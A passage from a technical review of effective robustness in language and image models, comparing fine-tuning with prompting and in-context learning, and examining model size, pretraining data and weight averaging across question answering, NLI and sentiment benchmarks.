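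The study trained most fully fine-tuned models only once, and another run might have given a different result. To check this, the researchers trained RoBERTa Large six times, changing the order of the training data and the starting values of the output layer. The differences in average ρ were negligible. This makes it less likely that random variation is masking large effects of the other methods, although RoBERTa Large could be unusually stable.

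### Choices that raised models above the trend

Models using zero-shot prompting and in-context learning formed a separate trend, with out-of-distribution accuracy well above what the baseline predicted from their SQuAD accuracy. Within the in-context group, SQuAD accuracy still predicted out-of-distribution accuracy.

Among few-shot models fine-tuned on 16 to 1,024 examples, those trained with span prediction stayed close to the baseline, while those trained with prompt fine-tuning rose above it and were more robust than any other models whose weights had changed.

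Both groups saw the same small amounts of SQuAD data, so limited exposure to SQuAD is not enough to produce a high ρ. The output method seems to matter as well. Awadalla and colleagues think a model trained to write its answer keeps some of the robustness it had before fine-tuning. This makes sense, because a span-prediction layer has to learn the task entirely from SQuAD, while a model that writes answers can build on an ability it already has.

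It is less clear how much of this advantage remains after training on the full dataset, but it is probably small. Awadalla and colleagues describe prompt fine-tuning in general as more robust than span prediction in their detailed results, but their summary lists only zero-shot, in-context and few-shot prompt fine-tuned models as exceptions to the trend.

The split also explains a disagreement between two concurrent papers. Liu and colleagues cite Awadalla and colleagues as having shown that few-shot fine-tuning improves robustness. Awadalla and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues as having found no extra robustness in few-shot models, and add that this matches their own results. Each description is true of one kind of few-shot fine-tuning.

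GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B had a higher ρ than even the other models with few-shot prompt fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that models with better zero-shot abilities generalise better after a little fine-tuning. But these two were also the only few-shot models with more than a billion parameters, and both are decoder-only, so the study cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and zero-shot ability. A few-shot T5 model of similar size would have been a useful comparison.

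### How large the advantage is

Awadalla and colleagues present their results in plots, without a table of ρ values. They write that the best model on SQuAD is fully fine-tuned and scores more than 10 points higher on that dataset than the best in-context model, but that the two have similar OOD accuracy.

From this we can roughly estimate the size of the effect. If two models have the same OOD accuracy, their values of ρ differ by the amount the baseline rises between their ID scores. Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 94 on SQuAD and 65 on the OOD tests and lies on the baseline, while the in-context model scores 83 and 65. If the baseline's slope w is 1, it predicts an OOD score of 36.7 for the in-context model, whose ρ is then +28. With a slope of 0.5, the prediction is 50.9 and ρ is +14. The inputs are assumptions, so these estimates could easily be off by several points. But unless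 the baseline is very flat, the advantage is much larger than the 1 to 3 points that separated most of the unusual models in the image and leaderboard studies from their neighbours.

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) give exact scores for a similar comparison in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*. They tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on six of the same OOD datasets, using a prompt with eight solved examples from the MRQA training datasets. The table compares GPT-3 with a T5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on SQuAD.

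| Dataset | Fine-tuned T5 | GPT-3 with eight examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | 94.9 | 87.8 | −7.1 |
| BioASQ | 77.9 | 86.2 | +8.3 |
| DROP | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DuoRC | 68.9 | 70.5 | +1.6 |
| RACE | 59.8 | 69.0 | +9.2 |
| RelationExtraction | 88.4 | 89.3 | +0.9 |
| TextbookQA | 54.3 | 84.8 | +30.5 |
| Average of the six OOD sets | 69.7 | 77.9 | +8.2 |

(Si and colleagues print an average of 77.2 for GPT-3, but their six scores average 77.9.)

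GPT-3 scores lower than T5 on SQuAD, so any rising baseline predicts a lower OOD score for it. But its average OOD score on these six datasets is 8.2 points higher, so its average ρ must be more than 8.2 points above T5's. This is stronger than the result in Awadalla and colleagues' study, where the best in-context model only matched the best fine-tuned one.

The average depends heavily on TextbookQA, though. Without it, GPT-3's lead shrinks to 3.8 points. GPT-3 is also slightly behind on DROP. This version of T5 seems to have had a particular problem with the textbook questions, since another version, which learned only a short prompt and kept its weights frozen, scored 66.8 on them.

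GPT-3 and T5 also differ in size and pretraining, so the gap may not be due to prompting alone. The examples in GPT-3's prompt came from several datasets, while T5 trained only on SQuAD. This difference seems unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-3's average score did not improve when Si and colleagues used examples from each test dataset instead. The examples seem mainly to show GPT-3 what the task is.

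### More training examples, less effective robustness

Awadalla and colleagues next studied the range between zero-shot prompting and full fine-tuning. They trained the GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, doubling the number each time. The models got better at SQuAD as the number rose, but their average ρ fell.

The researchers interpret this as overspecialisation. A pretrained GPT model can already answer some questions about many kinds of text, and from each SQuAD example it learns both how to answer questions in general and how to answer SQuAD questions in particular. For instance, SQuAD's question writers could see the passage, so a model may learn to look for words shared by the question and the passage. That would be less useful on NaturalQuestions, where people typed their questions into Google without seeing the passage. Liu and colleagues also found that the benefits of prompt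 fine-tuning fade as the training set grows.

A falling ρ does not mean that the model is getting more OOD questions wrong. Suppose the baseline has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, and a GPT model gets these scores:

| SQuAD examples | SQuAD | OOD | Baseline predicts | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | 35 | 26.9 | +8.1 |
| 1,024 | 75 | 56 | 52.5 | +3.5 |

In this hypothetical case, the extra examples cut ρ by more than half but raised OOD accuracy by 21 points, so using all 1,024 labelled examples is still the better choice. The real models probably followed a similar pattern, since OOD accuracy generally rose with SQuAD accuracy within each group. The decline in ρ means that training on more SQuAD examples raises OOD accuracy by less than the baseline predicts from the gain in SQuAD accuracy.

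### Choosing a model

A user who wants the most correct answers needs the model that is most accurate on the kind of data they will have. If half of their questions resemble SQuAD and half resemble the average of the other datasets, the best fine-tuned model in the study would be ahead of the best in-context model by more than 5 points overall. If none resemble SQuAD, the two would be about equal. The in-context model's higher ρ doesn't help this user, because it comes from a lower SQuAD score, not a higher OOD score.

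Prompting may still be preferable because it needs almost no labelled data and one model can serve many tasks. But it often requires a much larger network, which costs more to run. Fine-tuning can make even very small models useful on data similar to what they were trained on. Awadalla's publicly released model *opt-125m-squad* has 1,400 times fewer parameters than OPT-175B and scores 78.4 F1 on SQuAD.

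Users who can label some of their own data can fine-tune on it instead of SQuAD and avoid much of the shift. In *Catwalk*, Groeneveld, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) compared zero-shot models with models fine-tuned for each test dataset, using 17 datasets. The best fine-tuned models' improvement over random guessing was 62% greater than the zero-shot models', although the largest zero-shot model was about ten times the size of the largest fine-tuned one. Fine-tuned models did much better in every case. The comparison does not measure robustness, but it shows how much accuracy a user could give up by choosing a model for its ρ.

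Researchers can also use ρ to choose what to improve. The in-context models of 2022 had higher OOD accuracy than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD accuracy, but their SQuAD accuracy was still fairly low. If better models followed the same trend, they would overtake fine-tuned models on OOD data before matching them on SQuAD. GPT-3's results fit this prediction, since it trails T5 by 7 points on SQuAD but is already ahead on most of the other datasets. Awadalla and colleagues therefore recommend improving the ID accuracy of in-context learning.

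### Three datasets that differ from the average

The results on most individual datasets resembled the average, but three did not.

All the models scored about the same on the new Wikipedia questions as on SQuAD, much as the leaderboard models had. Ordinary models lose so little accuracy on this dataset that a robust model has almost nothing to regain, so prompting cannot show much of an advantage. Including the dataset in the average therefore makes the overall advantage look slightly smaller than it is on real shifts. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested over 20 models on various tasks and concluded more generally that some out-of-domain tests give no insight into robustness.

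SearchQA is a more serious exception. Among fine-tuned models, a higher SQuAD score brought less improvement on SearchQA than on other datasets. Most zero-shot and in-context models fell below the fine-tuned ones. Only the larger language models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT-175B, kept their advantage.

Part of the reason may be how the researchers ran the in-context tests. To fit the solved examples and the question into one prompt, they cut each example's passage to 100 tokens and the test passage to 200. The average SearchQA passage has 749 tokens, so the prompt usually included only about a quarter of the test passage, and the answer must often have been in the missing part. Fine-tuned models could take longer passages. For example, the settings the researchers released on Hugging Face for a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL allow passages of up to 600 tokens.

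But truncation is not a complete explanation. The researchers describe no such truncation for zero-shot prompts, which also did badly on SearchQA, and TriviaQA has even longer passages but is not among the exceptions. The two larger models may have succeeded because they learned many of the answers in pretraining and did not need the passage. Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 73.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no passage. If OPT-175B could do something similar with *Jeopardy!* questions, its high score on SearchQA would partly reflect general knowledge.

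On DROP, the trend is nonlinear. Fine-tuned models' DROP scores rise slowly until the models reach about 70 F1 on SQuAD, then rise quickly. Awadalla and colleagues compare this to the sudden improvements other researchers have seen as large language models grow. DROP's questions often require several steps, such as finding two quantities and comparing them, so a model that is unreliable at each step may get hardly any of them right.

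The bend can distort measurements of ρ. Suppose fully fine-tuned models score 25 on DROP at 80 on SQuAD, and 50 at 90. The straight line through those points on the logit scale predicts a DROP score of 4.8 for a model with 50 on SQuAD. If few-shot models at that level typically score 12, they will appear to have a ρ of about +7, even though they are ordinary models on the flat part of the curve. Prompted models are especially prone to this error because they tend to have lower SQuAD scores than the models that define the baseline.

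When results are averaged over all 15 datasets, this does not seem to be a big problem. Few-shot span-prediction models also have low SQuAD scores and lie close to the baseline. This suggests that the baseline is still about right at low scores, and that prompted models are above it for some other reason.

### Effects of the scoring and the prompts

Truncating passages affected other datasets besides SearchQA. In nine of the eleven MRQA datasets, passages average over 200 tokens, while SQuAD's average is well below that. Truncation must therefore have lowered in-context models' OOD scores more than their SQuAD scores. This would understate their ρ, so the advantage of in-context learning could be larger than it appears in the plots.

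Using F1 could have the opposite effect. A span-prediction model copies a short phrase from the passage, much as the human annotators did, but a prompted model may add extra words to a correct answer. If it answers "three newspapers" instead of "three" to the Notre Dame question, its F1 is only 0.67.

Wordy answers lower the score on every dataset, but their effect does not cancel out in ρ. The fine-tuned model from the earlier estimate scores 94 on SQuAD and 65 on the OOD tests. A prompted model that understands the passages equally well but loses a fifth of its F1 everywhere because of extra words would score 75.2 and 52. At a SQuAD score of 75.2, a baseline with a slope of 0.5 predicts an OOD score of 45, and one with a slope of 1 predicts 26. The prompted model's ρ would then be +7 or +26, although it is no better at handling unfamiliar text than the fine-tuned model. The baseline predicts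 a large OOD loss for a model that does poorly on SQuAD because such a model normally has trouble understanding the text, but a model that only has trouble with the answer format loses less.

The same effect could explain part of the decline in ρ between 16 and 1,024 training examples. A GPT model with more examples learns to give short answers in SQuAD's style, which would raise its scores on all the datasets and bring it closer to the baseline without making it less robust. Overspecialisation would also produce this decline. Grading answers by meaning instead of word overlap would help distinguish the two explanations.

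However, wordy answers cannot explain GPT-3's results, because extra words can only lower its OOD scores, which are higher than T5's. The format problem is more of a concern for weaker models, which have high ρ but low accuracy on every dataset.

### Limits of the comparison

All the fine-tuned models were trained on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that its Wikipedia passages may not be the best training data for a model meant for many domains. Models trained on news articles or film plots might lose less accuracy on other datasets, which might narrow the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. The choice of SQuAD also affects the horizontal axis, because zero-shot models were not trained on it. Shi and colleagues object to using a single reference test for models with different training data.

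The study is also weak evidence about whether pretraining text affects robustness. The size and content of the text vary along with the architecture, so Awadalla and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit from better text. They describe their results as similar to those for image classifiers, and summarise the image research as having found no robustness gains from different pretraining datasets. That summary is too strong, since some of the image models that Taori and colleagues found above the line had much more training data.

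## Model size, pretraining data and prompts across three tasks

The leaderboard study and the study by Awadalla and colleagues covered only question answering, and their models usually differed in several ways at once. Liu and colleagues varied model size, the amount of pretraining text and the use of prompts one at a time, and tested the effects on question answering, sentiment analysis and language inference (judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, as in SNLI). Only some of these changes raised average effective robustness (ρ), and the results depended on the task.

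### Comparing models at equal ID accuracy

It is hard to train a model to a particular ID accuracy, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model many times, on subsets of the training data of different sizes, and measured ID and OOD accuracy each time. They then interpolated to estimate the model's OOD accuracy at any ID accuracy between the measured ones. The same runs show how sample-efficient each model is, meaning how few labelled examples it needs to reach a given ID accuracy.

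Suppose a small and a large model get these scores:

| Model | Training examples | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 70% | 55% |
| Small | 10,000 | 80% | 63% |
| Large | 1,000 | 78% | 64% |

An ID accuracy of 78% is four-fifths of the way from 70% to 80%, so the small model's estimated OOD accuracy there is 55 + 0.8 × 8 = 61.4%. The large model scores 64%, which is 2.6 points higher at equal ID accuracy. It is also more sample-efficient, since the small model would need about 6,300 examples rather than 1,000 to reach 78% (interpolating on a logarithmic scale). With 1,000 examples each, the large model leads by 9 points on the OOD test, but the small model would gain 6.4 of those points by reaching 78% ID accuracy.

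The baseline is the small model's own curve, so the comparison does not depend on which other models are in a collection. In a mixed collection, a BERT model and a GPT-2 model differ in architecture, pretraining text and training objective as well as size, and any of these other differences could hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

When two models have equal ID accuracy, the more sample-efficient one has seen fewer labelled examples, so a higher ρ could come from the larger network or from training on less ID data. The comparison also works only where the models' curves cover the same ID accuracies, and a very small model may never reach the accuracy that a large one has after a few thousand examples.

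Liu and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each model and subset size, because the best learning rate and batch size depend on the amount of data. They kept the version with the highest ID accuracy. Without this step, a badly chosen learning rate could have made a model look less sample-efficient than it is.

### Test sets and average results

For language inference, models were trained on SNLI or on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. Each model was tested on the other dataset, on MedNLI, which contains clinical text, and on HANS, which tests whether a model predicts "entailment" just because two sentences share most of their words. This shortcut usually gives the right label in SNLI and MultiNLI, but it fails on pairs like "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge", where the first sentence does not imply the second. The shortcut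 gives the wrong label for half the examples in HANS, so a model that relies on it entirely scores 50%.

The sentiment models learned from IMDb film reviews or from SST-2, a dataset of single sentences. Liu and colleagues also tested them on Amazon reviews of films and television. The question-answering models learned from SQuAD or NaturalQuestions, and their OOD tests included TriviaQA, BioASQ and the four test sets from the leaderboard study. In all, Liu and colleagues plot 23 pairs of ID and OOD datasets.

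| Change | Language inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Almost no effect on ρ | Higher ρ | Almost no effect on ρ |
| More pretraining text | Higher ρ | Higher ρ | No significant effect on ρ |
| Prompt fine-tuning instead of standard fine-tuning | Higher ρ below about 1,000 examples | Higher ρ below about 130 examples | Not tested |
| Zero-shot prompting instead of prompt fine-tuning | No gain in ρ | No gain in ρ | Not tested |

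These are averages over the OOD test sets for each task. The first two changes improved sample efficiency on all three tasks, and prompt fine-tuning improved it on both tasks where it was tested. Needing fewer labelled examples is therefore not enough to make a model more robust.

### Model size

The five BERT models range from BERT Tiny, with 2 layers and about 4 million parameters, to BERT Large, with 24 layers and about 340 million. On language inference and question answering, the larger models scored higher on both the ID and OOD tests, but the relationship between the two scores stayed much the same across sizes. The question answering result agrees with what Awadalla and colleagues found within the BERT and GPT-2 series.

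On sentiment, larger models had a substantially higher average ρ, except that BERT Large showed no gain over BERT Base until the models reached about 92% on IMDb. Liu and colleagues suspect that BERT Large was unstable below that level, where it had fewer than 1,000 training examples.

Larger models had lower effective robustness when fine-tuned on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. They did better on SST-2, but their IMDb accuracy did not improve, so they fell below the smaller models' curve. Liu and colleagues attribute this to text length. SST-2 examples are single sentences, while IMDb reviews are a paragraph or more, and they argue that larger BERT models are no better at handling texts longer than those they were fine-tuned on. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by shortening the reviews. Relative robustness (τ) is about zero, so choosing a larger model would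 not lower accuracy on IMDb reviews, but it would help less than the SST-2 scores suggest.

BERT Large is very small by current standards. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on at most 128 language-inference examples and tested them on seven other datasets. They did not set out to match models on ID accuracy, but some of their models happen to match closely:

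| Model | Fine-tuned on | ID accuracy | Average of seven OOD sets | SciTail | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | SNLI | 94.2 | 60.3 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | SNLI | 94.3 | 60.2 | 68.8 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| OPT 13B | MultiNLI | 87.3 | 61.7 | 71.3 | 52.3 | 48.5 |
| OLMo2 32B | MultiNLI | 87.4 | 67.1 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 66.9 |

The two OPT models fine-tuned on SNLI have nearly the same ID accuracy and nearly the same average OOD accuracy, although one is 2.5 times larger. This fits the BERT result for language inference. OLMo2 32B averages 5.4 points more than OPT 13B, but the two also differ in pretraining, so size may not be the reason. OLMo2's ID score is also very uncertain, with a spread of ±12 points over three runs. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that recent GPT-type models are substantially more robust on language inference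 than encoder models such as BERT, but this difference could also have more than one cause.

OLMo2 32B is far ahead of OPT 13B on ANLI and PAWS but 17.6 points behind on SciTail. In their main experiment, Boglioni and colleagues studied such disagreements systematically by saving copies of each model during fine-tuning and measuring each copy's ρ against a curve fitted to that model's copies. Copies with a high ρ on one dataset did not consistently have a high ρ on the others, as they would tend to if robustness were one general property. The correlation was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the same pair could be positive for one model and negative for another. The correlations did not get stronger with model size. An average ρ is therefore a poor guide to any single dataset, as Liu and colleagues also found.

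The best recent evidence that size can raise OOD performance at similar ID performance comes from a more unusual task, predicting people's choices in psychology experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned language models to do this for 160 experiments and scored them by loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the participant's actual choice. Eight comparable models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had almost the same loss on new participants in familiar experiments, between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, their losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. The best model gave the actual choice about 28% more probability than the worst on unfamiliar experiments, but only about 3% more on familiar ones.

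Fine-tuning removed most of the large models' advantage on familiar experiments but little of it on unfamiliar ones. Before fine-tuning, a tenfold increase in the size of a Qwen3 model lowered loss by 0.062 on familiar experiments and 0.118 on unfamiliar ones. After fine-tuning, the same increase lowered it by 0.014 and 0.104.

This looks like a large effect of size on ρ, but there are two reasons for caution. First, human choices are partly random, so all eight models may be near the lowest achievable ID loss, in which case ID loss can't be used to tell which model has learned more. Second, the unfamiliar experiments involve new tasks, which is a bigger change than moving from encyclopedia articles to product reviews. Larger models may be better at working out a new task from its description, an ability that matters less when the task stays the same.

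*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found a smaller effect when it tested models on text split into tokens in unusual ways. On MGSM, a set of multilingual math problems, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored 44 or 45 on normal input. On the altered input, the smallest model lost 21% of its score and the largest lost 16%, a difference of roughly 2 points. But this shift is artificial, and in the image study, robustness to artificial shifts predicted little about robustness to natural ones.

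Scale can also narrow the gap between two kinds of text without raising ρ. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with different amounts of computation and compared how fast their losses fell on different test sets. With one pretraining collection, loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and mathematics questions at the smallest scale, but within 5% at the largest. Other gaps, such as those between some regional varieties of English, persisted or widened.

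Held and colleagues model each loss as a power of the computation C. If loss on familiar text is proportional to C^(−β₁) and loss on unfamiliar text to C^(−β₂), then the second loss is proportional to the first raised to the power β₂/β₁. On logarithmic axes, small and large models therefore fall on the same straight line. The slope of that line accounts for a narrowing gap between the two losses, while ρ measures a model's distance from the line.

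### Amount of pretraining text

For the second comparison, Liu and colleagues used versions of RoBERTa Base pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. They describe the data as web text, but *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) describes it as Wikipedia articles and books from Smashwords, a self-publishing site, and counts words instead of tokens. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who built the models in *Learning Which Features Matter*, kept the proportions of the two sources roughly constant. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of data quantity, because the choice of text can also substantially affect how performance carries over, as *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found.

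More pretraining text raised average ρ on language inference and sentiment. In question answering, it made no significant difference on average, but models with more pretraining did better on BioASQ at equal SQuAD accuracy. Liu and colleagues do not explain this exception. BioASQ uses medical abstracts, so a model may need a lot of text to see enough technical vocabulary.

An experiment by Warstadt and colleagues suggests how pretraining could raise ρ. They fine-tuned models on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. In one case, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different labels. Models with little pretraining tended to follow the word-order rule, although they could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fitted. The publicly released RoBERTa Base,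 pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical rule with some regularity.

Two models with the same ID accuracy can rely on different rules, and the model with the better rule will do better on data where the other rule fails. Warstadt and colleagues used artificial sentences, so their experiment does not show how often this happens in real datasets, but it suggests that 1 billion words may be too few to see the full benefit. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models learned most grammatical features from 100 million words or fewer, while performance on harder language-understanding tasks improved fastest beyond 1 billion words and was still rising at 30 billion.

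The lack of an effect on question answering might therefore not hold for models with more pretraining. The leaderboard results make a large effect unlikely, though. XLNET-123 was pretrained on much more text than BERT-Large, yet the two fell on almost the same line relating performance on SQuAD to performance on Amazon.

Current models are pretrained on far more text, and at that scale adding more can do harm. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on the ID test than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and it also did worse on several other benchmarks. After fine-tuning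 to answer questions about images, ID performance did not fall, but performance on some of the other benchmarks did.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a network's weights more sensitive to change. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights reduced performance more the longer a model had been pretrained. To rule out quirks of the OLMo run, they also pretrained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and chose the fine-tuning learning rate that gave the best ID results. For models fine-tuned on mathematics, code or film-review data, very long pretraining eventually worsened predictions of ordinary web text without a similar decline on the ID test.

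Springer and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for other tasks and general web text, so they measure how much a model forgets during fine-tuning rather than ρ on one task with a new source of data. The effect also depends on the ratio of text to model size. The OLMo-1B model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens had about 3,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the best-trained RoBERTa in Liu and colleagues' study had about 8 words per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. More pretraining text may therefore raise ρ when a model has had little, as in the RoBERTa experiments, but stop helping or reduce OOD performance when a small model has had an extreme amount.

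### Prompt fine-tuning

BERT can fill in a blank but cannot write long answers. To fine-tune it with a prompt, a researcher might add "It was" and a blank to the end of a film review, and train the model to predict "great" for positive reviews and "terrible" for negative ones. In standard fine-tuning, a classifier added to the model has to learn what the labels mean from the training examples alone. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on BERT Base. They left out question answering because this kind of prompt does not suit that task.

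With few training examples, prompt fine-tuning gave higher sample efficiency and a higher average ρ. Both advantages shrank as the training set grew and disappeared at about 1,000 examples for language inference and 130 for sentiment. The threshold may be lower for sentiment because a new classifier needs fewer examples to learn two labels than to learn the three relations of language inference.

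BERT Base, trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, was another exception to the average result. Prompts reduced the number of examples it needed but did not raise ρ.

*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) found that prompts also help against deliberate attacks. It fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on different amounts of data and compared models with equal accuracy on unaltered text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models fine-tuned with prompts were more accurate on adversarially altered text. On AG News, a set of news articles, fine-tuning with prompts on 5% of the training examples gave about the same robustness as standard fine-tuning on all of them. The advantage may last longer against attacks than on natural shifts, but the two results are hard to compare because the tasks also differ.

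### The disagreement over zero-shot prompting

Liu and colleagues tested BERT Base and a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with zero-shot prompts, and the results lay on or below the trend for prompt fine-tuned BERT Base. This surprised them, because a zero-shot model sees no labelled ID examples and so should have the highest ρ. Awadalla and colleagues, by contrast, found zero-shot models more robust than fully fine-tuned ones in question answering.

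Part of this conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose that, at an ID accuracy of 60%, standard fine-tuning gives 50% on the OOD tests, prompt fine-tuning gives 55% and zero-shot prompting gives 53%. The zero-shot model would then count as robust against standard fine-tuning (ρ = +3 points) but not against prompt fine-tuning (ρ = −2 points).

This does not remove the conflict entirely. In question answering, average ρ fell as the number of SQuAD examples rose from 16 to 1,024, which suggests that ρ should be highest with no examples. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a few examples do no harm, at least on classification tasks.

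This may be because the tasks differ. To do well on language inference, a model has to know where annotators draw the line between "neutral" and "contradiction", which is partly a matter of convention. SNLI, MultiNLI and MedNLI use the same three labels, so a few examples from one dataset can help on the others. A question such as "Who wrote this letter?" needs less explanation, so the first few SQuAD examples may teach a model less that is useful on other datasets.

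Scoring may also explain why the zero-shot advantage in question answering shrank or disappeared in classification. Question answering penalizes wordy answers, which can inflate a prompted model's ρ. In classification, the model chooses from a fixed set of labels, so it cannot lose points for extra words.

BERT Base is a weak zero-shot model, and a weak classifier can show little robustness. For example, one that guesses at random among the three inference labels scores about 33% on MultiNLI, SNLI and MedNLI regardless of its training. GPT-3 is much stronger, but it differs from BERT Base in size, architecture and pretraining, so comparing it with BERT's trend loses the main advantage of the study's design.

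Liu and colleagues tested only one small model and one large one, which is too little evidence to overturn the question-answering result. They do show that avoiding ID examples does not guarantee a higher ρ. They also suggest that zero-shot and few-shot models might do better on tasks that require writing text, because such tasks are closer to what the models learned in pretraining.

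## How fine-tuning changes robustness compared with prompting

Prompted question-answering models had higher effective robustness (ρ) than fully fine-tuned ones, and average ρ fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Awadalla and colleagues suggested that fine-tuned models overspecialise, learning patterns peculiar to their fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning could also lower ρ by overwriting, and so damaging, general features that the network learned in pretraining.

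Protecting the pretrained weights during fine-tuning should preserve effective robustness (ρ) if the main problem is that fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned in pretraining, but not if the main problem is that the model overspecialises to the fine-tuning data. Even prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, may lead a model to pick up a misleading pattern from the examples in the prompt.

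A gap in ρ between prompted and fine-tuned models may also have causes other than fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, object that most earlier comparisons set a very large prompted model against a much smaller fine-tuned one. Si and colleagues, for instance, compared GPT-3 with a version of RoBERTa that has about 500 times fewer parameters. In such comparisons, the fine-tuned model has usually been trained on a whole dataset while the prompted one has been given only a handful of examples, and the two may also give their answers in different formats. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

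### Image models during fine-tuning

Researchers have tracked effective robustness (ρ) during fine-tuning most closely in image models. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues measured ρ after every epoch. They pretrained some networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They pretrained others on JFT-300M and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. In both groups, ρ rose at first, peaked and then shrank. By the end of fine-tuning, it had vanished on newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, but some remained on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions such as paintings and sculptures. Networks trained from random weights had little ρ at any point.

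ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness (ρ) fell, so stopping fine-tuning early would have preserved ρ but left OOD accuracy lower. Peak ρ was higher for larger networks, for larger and more diverse pretraining collections, and for harder fine-tuning examples. At its peak, one network correctly classified 237 images that none of the ordinary models got right, about 10% of all such images. After full fine-tuning, its pattern of errors was much more like that of the ordinary models.

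Andreassen and colleagues also tested the overwriting explanation. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time fine-tuning had brought it to 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more ρ than it did without them. This makes overwriting a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because accuracy on the old task is only one measure of what a network has kept.

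### Averaging weights from before and after

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to keep some of the lost robustness. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged its old and new weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

θ₀ denotes the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning, and α the fine-tuned model's share of the mix. If a weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original.

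Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points usually gives a network no more accurate than random guessing. The method works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and stays close enough to it that accuracy remains high all along the straight line between θ₀ and θ₁. The two models also complement each other, because the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each has more influence where it is more often right.

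The table gives their accuracies for one CLIP model. We can estimate ρ on ImageNetV2 using the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues published for that test, which has a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 on the logit scale.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | ImageNetV2 | Baseline predicts for ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 64.7 | +5.8 |
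| New output layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 75.5 | +0.3 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 77.7 | +1.8 |

Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points but removed all of the model's effective robustness (ρ) there. It also lowered average accuracy on the five shifted sets by 4.8 points. Most of that loss came from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard network gets wrong, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 65.4%. The averaged model had the highest accuracy on every dataset, including ImageNet. Its relative robustness (τ) compared with ordinary fine-tuning was +8.3 points on the five shifted sets.

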